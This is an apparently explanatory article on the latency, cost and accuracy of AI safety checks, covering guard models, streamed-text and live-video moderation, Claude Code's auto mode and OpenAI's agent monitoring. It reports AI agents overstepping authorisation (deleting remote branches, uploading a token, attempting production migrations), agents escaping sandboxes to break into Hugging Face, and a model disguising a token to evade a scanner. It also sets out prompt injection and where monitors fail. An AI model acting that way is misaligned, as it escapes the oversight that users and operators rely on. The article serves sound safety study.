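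Rented hardware costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, so the price comparison depends on traffic. Below roughly 15 to 30 calls a minute, paying for the large models by the token is cheaper than renting one accelerator. At 3,000 calls a minute, it costs 100 to 200 times as much, which agrees with the article's "two orders of magnitude". GPT-6 Luna, the cheap guard model in the earlier price example, costs nearly five times as much as the accelerator at Airbnb's volume and is less accurate. Gibson and Elmalaha still recommend a large model with a good prompt for tasks with little traffic or with rules that change every week, too quickly for anyone to collect enough training examples.

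### What reasoning costs a guard model, and what it buys

A guard model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu built an 8-billion-parameter model called ARBITER that does this (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026). It first writes the most plausible harmless interpretation of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, then a comparison of the two. It then gives a label and lists the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. The reasoning has a budget of 88 tokens.

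On a single H100 accelerator, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard model that doesn't reason. The faster model would easily meet Airbnb's deadline, but ARBITER would take more than three times as long as allowed.

The gain in accuracy is small, and it is unclear how much of it comes from reasoning. Across nine combinations of training and test data, ARBITER's F1 was on average 1.5 points (out of 100) higher than that of the same base model trained without reasoning, with differences ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.3. The two models were also trained differently. Standard training gives every output token equal weight, so the single label token has little influence next to dozens of reasoning tokens. ARBITER's training averages the error separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output. When Islam and colleagues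 used standard training with the same reasoning, F1 fell below that of the model without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. They didn't try ARBITER's training method on a model without reasoning, which might also have improved.

Two people reviewed 200 of ARBITER's outputs and found that in about 15% of them, the final label didn't agree with the reasoning in the written comparison.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, report a much smaller overhead. Reasoning added 170.7% to the time per example, or 34.9% when the model wrote only one sentence. Their baseline took 0.019 seconds, so the totals come to 0.051 and 0.026 seconds, which would fit almost any deadline.

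These times are probably a poor guide to how long a user would wait, though, because they are averages from eight accelerators that processed many examples together, so they mostly measure throughput. The full reasoning in the training data averaged 300 tokens. Writing that many in 0.051 seconds would take 0.17 milliseconds per token, about a hundred times as fast as the decoding speed in the ADTGuard timings. A user waiting for one verdict would wait far longer than 0.051 seconds. ARBITER's tenfold increase is the better guide for a check with a deadline, because it comes from a test whose throughput matches processing one prompt at a time.

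Sreedhar and colleagues measured accuracy on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, which are rules that the guard model was not trained on and receives in its prompt, such as a ban on giving tax advice.

| Guard model | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
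| Trained both ways, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard benchmarks, reasoning raised scores by about one point, and one sentence of reasoning did as well as fifteen. On custom policies, full reasoning raised scores by more than three points, while a single sentence gave less than a third of that gain.

The fourth row is the most useful for an operator with a deadline. This model was trained on examples with and without reasoning, and a marker at the start of the prompt selects the mode. With reasoning off, it wrote no extra tokens and did at least as well on the standard benchmarks as the models that reason. Most of the benefit on those benchmarks seems to come from training on reasoning, which happens only once. Switching reasoning on still helps with unfamiliar policies, and NVIDIA recommends the same for *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*,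 its guard model with such a switch.

### Giving the label before the explanation

Some businesses need a written reason for every blocked message, for example to satisfy auditors. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), a guard system for text, images and audio, is trained to write its label first and its explanation second. The server reads the output as it arrives and acts as soon as the label is complete, so the user doesn't wait for the explanation, which is logged a little later.

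For text, the label was ready after a median of 65 milliseconds and the full response after 653. At the 99th percentile, the times were 77 and 1,100 milliseconds, so acting on the label without waiting for the full response also makes the delay much more predictable. In a separate test that limited the model to two output tokens, the median was 26 milliseconds, so the model probably spends much of the 65 milliseconds writing the formatting tags around the label.

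An explanation that comes after the label can't change it, but training on it could still teach the model what to look for. Avinash and colleagues compared several output formats, and the table gives each format's F1 (out of 100) for detecting violations in text.

| What the model writes | Toxicity | Sexism | Privacy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 82.7 | 92.7 | 69.3 | 96.6 |
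| Label, then explanation | 79.6 | 95.0 | 74.7 | 94.8 |
| Reasoning, then label | 78.2 | 89.9 | 61.2 | 94.1 |

Reasoning before the label was the slowest format and the least accurate in all four categories. After a manual review, Avinash and colleagues suspect that the model "overthinks" and reaches far-fetched interpretations. Writing the explanation after the label improved accuracy in two categories and reduced it in the other two. The privacy results are the least certain because that test contained only 121 violations in text.

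The server still generates the whole explanation, so this format takes nearly as much compute as one in which the model reasons first. An operator who needs reasons only for blocked content could stop the model after a label that allows the message. The explanation may not describe what led to the label, because the model writes it after the decision is fixed.

### Live video

Runway, which makes video-generation models, used to scan the user's prompt and any uploaded image or video, generate the new video, then scan the result and either show it or block it. This doesn't work for live generation, because people watch the video while the model is still producing it.

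McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that Runway designed and tested for its coming live models. It has four steps:

1. A fast check of the user's input runs before generation starts.
2. While the video plays, the system sends frames from it to a guard model.
3. If the guard model finds prohibited content, the system halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check examines it as a whole.

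The guard model is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it about as fast as a model with 4 billion. According to Zentropi's page for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a version that accepts images, the model outputs a binary label under a policy that the customer writes. ROOST, whose community for open safety models lists a CoPE-B model, notes that guard models that write hundreds of tokens of reasoning per decision have been slow or expensive to run on all of a busy platform's content. Video makes this worse because each second contains many frames to check.

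A review takes less than half a second on average. Meanwhile, the viewer sees the frame under review and those that follow it, which comes to 12 frames in half a second at 24 frames a second. McDowell puts the exposure at less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another. One second is the safer figure for planning, because the exposure also includes the time before the system picks a bad frame to send and the time it takes to stop the stream. Some reviews also take longer than the average, and Runway gives no p99.

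In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content before the model generated any video. Borderline prompts were more likely to get through, and they sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the video was stopped. A glimpse of nudity may be tolerable, but any exposure to some other material would be a failure, so preventing it depends almost entirely on the input check. Runway also compares all user uploads with databases of known child abuse material and runs a separate classifier to detect new material of that kind.

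Runway could avoid the glimpses by delaying the video until each frame had passed review, as broadcasters do with live television. The delay would add at least half a second to every viewer's wait and would work only if the slowest reviews also finished in time.

The final check examines the whole video because a frame that looks acceptable alone may be a problem in context. A picture of someone lying on the floor, for example, could come from a yoga lesson or from the end of an assault. Faster frame checks can't fix this, since the missing information is in other frames. By the time the final check finishes, the user has already watched the video, so it can block the official download but not a screen recording.

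Runway hasn't published how often the frame check misses prohibited content or halts harmless streams. A false alarm is more disruptive at Runway than at Airbnb because it interrupts a stream the user is already watching.

### Streamed text, in chunks or token by token

Streamed text raises the same problem as live video, but an operator can delay text briefly without anyone noticing. The main decision is how much text to collect before each check.

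NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes the streaming options in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language models. It suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and 128 tokens for lower latency. By default, each check also includes the last 50 tokens of earlier text to detect violations that cross a chunk boundary. This overlap is short, so if a reply names a chemical in its first sentence and gives the quantities 300 tokens later, no single check covers both.

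The table shows how chunk size affects a 500-token answer if the model writes 100 tokens a second and the server releases text only after checking it. Regardless of chunk length, the first three rows use the 36 milliseconds per call that Yu and colleagues measured for their sentence-level guard model. The last row uses ADTGuard's 2.3 milliseconds per token.

| Text per check | Checks per answer | First text visible after |
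|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 5.04 s |
| 200 tokens | 3 | 2.04 s |
| 10 tokens | 50 | 0.14 s |
| 1 token | 500 | 0.01 s |

With 200-token chunks, the model spends nearly all of the two-second wait generating the first chunk. A setting in NeMo Guardrails avoids this wait by sending tokens to the user immediately and checking them when the chunk is full. The user may then read 200 unchecked tokens, plus about four more that arrive during the check. If the check fails, the toolkit inserts an error message into the stream, and the application must handle the text already on the screen.

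Small chunks work only if the guard model keeps pace. If a check takes d seconds, a chunk has n tokens and the model writes v tokens a second, the guard model keeps up as long as

d ≤ n / v

If each check takes 36 milliseconds and covers a 10-token chunk, checking can keep up with a model that generates up to 278 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, chunks must be at least four tokens long. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies the same comparison to single tokens. If the guard model checks a token faster than the main model generates one, its verdict arrives before the next token goes out. Otherwise, the text appears at the guard model's speed, which would be only 28 tokens a second at 36 milliseconds per token.

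Checking every token therefore requires a method that uses much less compute than a separate guard model. Like Anthropic's probe, ADTGuard reads the main model's activations. It has about 16 million parameters, and for each token it selects the four layers of the main model that seem most informative. It keeps a running state from token to token, so it doesn't have to reread the answer. The server withholds each token until ADTGuard has scored it.

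In the test with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, ADTGuard raised the total time from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12%. It added 2.3 milliseconds per token, which hardly changed for prompts between 128 and 2,048 tokens. The first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, and someone reading the answer as it streamed would not notice either delay.

ADTGuard's 2.3 milliseconds per token added 12% to the generation time in the test because the model was slow, taking about 19 milliseconds per token. With a model that writes a token every 10 milliseconds, the same check would add 23%. The test ran the model and the safeguard in turn, so a server that started on the next token while ADTGuard scored the last one could avoid some of this delay.

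Chunked checks can still finish sooner overall. For the 160-token answers that Yu and colleagues used, ADTGuard would add about 370 milliseconds in total, compared with 36 milliseconds for sentence checks that run while the model writes. With single-token checks, however, the user never waits for a chunk to fill, and the server can stop in the middle of a sentence.

### Early alarms and false alarms

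Checking every token also creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm on a harmless answer. How often false alarms happen depends heavily on how the checker is trained. The simplest approach labels every token of a harmful answer as harmful, which causes the false alarms that Anthropic designed its probe training to avoid. In one test, ADTGuard trained this way wrongly stopped 137 of 467 safe answers (29%) and missed 10 of 533 unsafe ones.

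*ADTGuard* changes the training labels, whereas Anthropic reweighted the loss. After each round of training, it finds where the safeguard's own risk score rose in a harmful answer, treats that point as the likely start of the harm, and lowers the targets for the tokens before it. This cut false alarms to 38 (8%) but raised misses to 31 (6%). The F1 score for complete answers improved by only one point, so testing only complete answers would have hidden most of the difference.

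These scores count an unsafe answer as detected whether the alarm comes at the first harmful token or the last. In one example from the paper, a user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight, and ADTGuard stopped the answer at token 105 of 236. This prevented six further suggestions, but the user had already received four. Withholding each token until it passes the check hides the token that triggers the alarm, but not any harmful tokens that passed earlier.

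In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) measure detection delay, the fraction of an output that has already gone by when a correct alarm comes. They also ask how complicated the alarm rule has to be. Their system, CRC Monitor, uses a separate model called a verifier to score the output at every step, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold.

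To set the threshold, the operator collects n safe outputs and counts how many false alarms F each candidate would have caused. The monitor uses the highest threshold that satisfies

(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false positive rate the operator will accept. The added 1 allows for the chance that new outputs turn out slightly worse than the sample. With 100 safe outputs and a limit of 20%, the threshold may cause at most 19 false alarms. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 safe outputs without a single false alarm among them. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and only if live traffic resembles the sample, which attackers have every reason to prevent.

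The rival method, e-valuator, trains a classifier for every step to estimate how much more likely the whole history of scores is in a failed output than in a successful one. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the research, gives results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. "Alarm point" means the detection delay.

| Task | Caught, CRC Monitor | Caught, e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
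|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Math, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful answers (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Attacks over several turns | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

In the first three rows, a single score does practically as well as the full history and raises the alarm at least as early. In the fourth row, the single score misses many more harmful conversations, and its earlier alarms do little to make up for that. The delay covers only the cases each monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only the obvious ones will look fast. The figures would be almost the same if e-valuator caught the same 32% of conversations as the single score, just as early, and another 22% at the end.

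The quality of the score matters more than the rule. The verifier for FineHarm was trained on that dataset's own training examples, while the verifier for the attacks was Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that takes no extra compute, the lowest probability that the main model gave to any token in a step. At a false-alarm limit of about 30% on Mistral's math solutions, this score caught around half of the wrong ones, while the verifier caught over 90%. But that verifier has 7 billion parameters, as many as Mistral, and has to run at every step.

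Whether a 20% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the model fails. Mistral got 74% of the math problems wrong, so if the monitor catches 80% of those and stops 20% of the correct solutions, 92% of its alarms are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 10% wrong, so with the same false-alarm rate and nearly the same detection rate, 71% of the alarms would stop a correct solution. Harmful requests make up far less than 10% of ordinary chat, so at similar rates an even larger share of alarms would be false.

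A lower limit on false alarms makes detections later and fewer, so the right limit depends on what an alarm does. A 20% false alarm rate is unacceptable for a chat product if each alarm ends the answer. If an alarm only pauses the text, at most once per answer, while a stronger guard model takes half a second to decide, that rate delays the average harmless answer by 0.1 seconds.

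## Claude Code: checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Checking its actions takes time and computing at every step. A half-second delay hardly matters when it happens once per chat answer, but it may happen a hundred times in a single agent task.

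Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely. They could also turn the requests off, but an unchecked agent can do damage. Inside Anthropic, Claude had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager, meaning that Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized.

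In auto mode, a guard model, rather than the user, checks Claude's actions before they run. Anthropic tuned the guard model mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource that Claude mistook for its own.

### From tool call to verdict

An action goes through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt.
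2. If no rule applies, file reads, searches and most edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked.
3. For nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, the guard model outputs one token, to block or allow.
4. If the token is a block, the same model judges the action again, but writes out its reasoning before the verdict.
5. If the reasoned verdict is also a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

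Most actions never reach the guard model. To keep dangerous ones from skipping this check, auto mode suspends any user rule that would let arbitrary code run unchecked, such as one that allows every Python command. According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became stricter on September 23, 2026. When the guard model runs on Anthropic's servers, it now also checks shell commands that only read data, and those confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment), before they run.

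The one-token filter has instructions to "err on the side of blocking". The reasoned review gets the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the server can read nearly all of it from the KV cache. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $20 per million output tokens, reading a 20,000-token transcript costs 8 cents from scratch and 0.4 cents from the cache. The review's 200 tokens of reasoning cost another 0.4 cents, so caching cuts its total cost from 8.4 cents to 0.8 cents.

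Anthropic hasn't published how long either verdict takes. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says only that there may be a small impact on token use, cost and latency. The timings from the earlier chat example allow a rough estimate. They were 0.2 seconds for a one-token verdict and 2 more for 200 tokens of reasoning. At those speeds, checking 100 harmless actions would take 20 seconds for the filter and 17 for reviews of the 8.5% it flags, or 37 in total. Reasoning about all 100 would take 220 seconds.

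### What the guard model reads

The guard model receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the calls. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for Claude, but not read-only tool calls.

Anthropic removes the explanations because Claude might produce a convincing but false one, such as that the user had already approved the action. It removes the results because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. If a page tells Claude to send the project's passwords to some address, the guard model receives Claude's attempt to send them, which the user never asked for, but not the page itself.

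The guard model isn't given Claude's text or the tool results, so if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", it can't check whether Claude looked up that name or invented it. But when Anthropic added both, the guard model did worse on overeager actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out the results probably also saves a lot of compute, because file contents and logs are often the longest part of a coding session, and each check might otherwise have to process them again.

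A separate classifier scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. Anthropic has also begun to give the guard model facts that the transcript may lack. Claude Code checks whether a repository has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and whether a destination is public before Claude uploads code to it. It then passes the results to the guard model.

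### What the reasoned review gains and loses

Anthropic tested the original version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Filter and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

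The review cleared 95% of the harmless calls that the filter had flagged, which cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. At 8.5%, false positives alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked calls, so auto mode would be little use for long tasks. At 0.4%, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 calls.

The review also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had stopped, and 4% of the leaks. It can overturn a block but never add one, so it can only raise the miss rate. The size of this increase is uncertain for overeager actions, because the 17% miss rate reflects only nine misses among 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The default guard model is now Sonnet 5 and Anthropic has changed its rules, so current rates may differ.

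In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. Written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify an action this way, which may be why the review allows actions that the filter stops. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

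A block is only weak evidence that an action was dangerous. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with just 26 harmless checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic presents the fact that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block as evidence that auto mode is effective, but false positives alone could produce that rate.

### How well people do the same job

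A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test is to show users commands they should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

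The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode let through. If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Someone guarding a company's database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report false positive rates for the testers or auto mode in this study, so auto mode's higher catch rate could partly come from blocking more actions overall. Still, real users would have to catch more than six times as much as the testers did to match auto mode.

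Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its more frequent requests to run a particular action. This difference is consistent with approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as requests become more frequent, though the reason may be that plans are more debatable than commands.

If Claude Code asked a person only when the filter and the review disagreed, it would prompt them about eight times per 100 harmless actions checked. If people caught 17% of the dangerous actions they were asked about, as the testers did early on, the miss rate for overeager actions would fall only from 17% to about 15%. It might fall further if people took the rarer prompts more seriously.

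Manual review is also slow. A user who spends five seconds on each of 100 prompts delays the agent by over eight minutes, and if the user is away, the agent waits until they return.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and some may switch to manual approval for their riskiest work.

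Outside tests of how much the guard model adds have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the guard model. The guard model's overall miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

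Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so this test shows mainly that the models themselves resist such attacks.

### Who pays for the guard model

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging users on those plans, and on its Ultra plan, for the guard model's tokens. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company also dropped the charge on September 19 for Enterprise and API customers and for those who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For these customers, the guard model runs by default on the server as part of the session's ordinary requests.

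Customers may still have to pay if they opt out of the server-side check, or if their cloud platform doesn't offer it and Claude Code has to make separate guard calls. Otherwise Anthropic pays, which gives it a direct interest in keeping reasoned reviews rare.

### A guard model that explains every verdict

Researchers have measured how long it takes to check an agent's actions in other systems. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to judge each tool call before it runs. They timed it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. A check took 599.9 milliseconds, and the agent made 4.22 calls per task, so checking added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

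StepGuard generates an average of 195.5 tokens per check, which works out to about 3 milliseconds per token if generation takes up nearly all of the check's time. A one-token filter like Claude Code's could avoid most of that time on harmless calls.

The 7.24% also depends on how slow the agent is. The agent in this test spent about 7.7 seconds per call on everything except the check. If an agent needed only 2 seconds, the same guard model would take up 23% of the time. The check would add a minute to a coding session with 100 checked calls.

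A guard model that blocks too readily may also run more often, because the agent tries again. ShieldAgent, an older guard model in the comparison, passed only 42% of safe actions in one test. On AgentDojo it ran 5.86 times per task and took 5.25 seconds.

With a delay of 2.53 seconds, StepGuard cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. That drop in completed tasks may matter more to an operator than the delay.

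### Rules that need no model

Some faults in a command can be detected without a language model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a checker for shell commands that tests whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists on the computer, and whether the program accepts the options given. The median check took 2.55 milliseconds, so 235 of them take as long as one StepGuard check. The 99th percentile was 3.05 milliseconds. These times exclude a slower one-time step in which the checker reads each program's help text.

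In a test with 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors with no false positives. Every false positive came from an option that the program accepts but that the checker hadn't found in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands only when they fail the exact syntax or program checks, and giving a warning when an option is in doubt.

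Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, so the test doesn't show how often real agents make such errors. In a small trial with a Claude model, all 42 commands were valid.

These rules check only whether a command can run as written, so a correctly spelled command that deletes a production database passes all three checks. Other rules can forbid particular commands, and engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use them alongside auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, and leave the rest to the guard model.

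A ban of this kind matches the text of a command, so an agent can get around it without meaning to, for example by putting the same deletion in a script. Claude Code's guard model has instructions to judge what the script would do. However, a written ban stays in force when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. If a user instead tells Claude in conversation not to upload anything, the guard model enforces that only while the message is still in the transcript, and the shortening may remove it.

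### Why an action can justify a wait

A blocking check delays a tool call less than it delays a streamed answer. The call can't run until Claude has finished writing it, so the check adds only its own running time.

The benefit is also larger when nobody can undo the action. Suppose p is the chance that an action is dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions the check catches, and L the loss that nobody could repair if the check ran afterwards. On the other side, w is the wait, f is the false positive rate and R is the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is worthwhile if

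p × d × L > w + f × R

With the earlier timings, the average wait is 0.37 seconds. If a wrong block delays the agent by 30 seconds, a false positive rate of 0.4% adds 0.12 seconds per action, for a total of 0.49. If one checked action in 10,000 is dangerous and the guard model catches 83% of those, blocking saves more time than it uses if the average dangerous action would permanently destroy more than about 1.6 hours of work. Deleting a production database without a backup easily exceeds that threshold, though overwriting a scratch file doesn't.

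L is small for most chat answers because a reader can ignore a bad answer, and a later correction still helps if the reader hasn't acted on it. Weapons instructions are an exception because nobody can take them back once someone has read them, and Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers also block those. A program that automatically acts on a model's text also leaves no time for a correction.

Whether a command is reversible can depend on the situation. Resetting a repository is harmless if it contains no unsaved work, so Claude Code checks for unsaved work before the guard model decides. Damage that is reversible in principle can also last if nobody notices it. Althoubi tested edits that specify their place in a file by line number. After the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong lines without any error message. Edits that had to quote the exact text to be replaced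 failed with an error instead, so the agent could try again.

Claude Code exempts edits inside the project from checks because developers can review and undo them through version control. An unchecked edit could still add code that sends passwords to a stranger. Auto mode checks for this when Claude commits the change or uploads it to a shared repository, which is the last chance to stop the code before other people's systems run it.

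## Checks that run after the answer: OpenAI's monitoring and Claude's self-assessment

Claude Code leaves ordinary edits unchecked because a developer can undo them later. An operator can likewise deliver any output first and check it afterwards if somebody can repair the damage. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the guard model can reason for minutes, read a whole session instead of one message, and compare conversations from different days. However, the check can only limit what happens after the first harmful output, because that output has already been delivered.

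When a check has no deadline, its cost depends mostly on how much the operator wants to know. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then used other models to analyze about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript.

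The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much broader and shallower review. Months after the conversations, a model read the human side of all 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197, or nine in a million. A review like this can show whether anyone might have misused the model while the filters were off, but it happens too late to block an answer.

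### Reading finished coding sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own employees use. The monitor reviews each session after it ends, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models, reads the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. It looks for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

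Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, so reviewers have time to read each one properly. Claude Code users, who approved 93% of permission requests, had no such filter to reduce the number they reviewed.

Reading the whole session also reveals things that a check on single actions would miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a model built to work alone for very long periods. A scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password, in a command. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model had written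 in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Waiting for the end of a session works badly for such a model, because its sessions can last days or weeks. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads each session as it runs and can pause the session for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged all the remaining misses low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

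### From a flag to a pause

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but it covered only the work OpenAI considered riskiest and wasn't running on the agents that escaped. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company says the system it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so the system might take longer to notice a new kind of attack.

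OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the expanded system in August, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) followed in October with names for its layers. Together they describe this sequence:

1. Probes read the model's activations at every token it writes, much as Anthropic's jailbreak probe does.
2. A model-based reviewer examines what the probes flag.
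3. An investigative agent, and then a further automated investigation, can take over from the reviewer. The costlier stages look at tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
4. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity.
5. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

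Under the last rule, a team that is still debating a case after half an hour has to pause the work. This wastes some of OpenAI's training time, but it doesn't leave a possible intrusion running while people argue.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. Even if both targets are met, the agent could therefore keep working for up to 60 minutes and 35 seconds after the monitor flags its activity. The total delay after the agent does something wrong can be longer, because the first half hour starts only when the monitor flags the activity.

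### What the 20% measures

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the share varies widely between workloads. Inference compute is the compute used to run a model rather than train it.

In August this covered all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools. It also covered all other tool use by Astra, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The figure did not include ordinary customer chats.

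The 20% therefore applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. The overhead on all its inference would be 2% if it monitored a tenth and 10% if it monitored half. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose the share, and a spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring.

Most of the 20% probably goes to the later stages. Reflection AI's probe reduced its model's output by at most 4.8%, and by much less with a separate accelerator. If OpenAI's probes are similar, at least 15 of the 20 units go to reviewers and investigators. If investigating a session took as much compute as the session itself, 15 units would cover about one session in seven. If it took ten times as much, they would cover one in 67. Anthropic's jailbreak cascade adds only about 1%, but its second stage scores a single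 exchange and doesn't reconstruct hours of an agent's activity.

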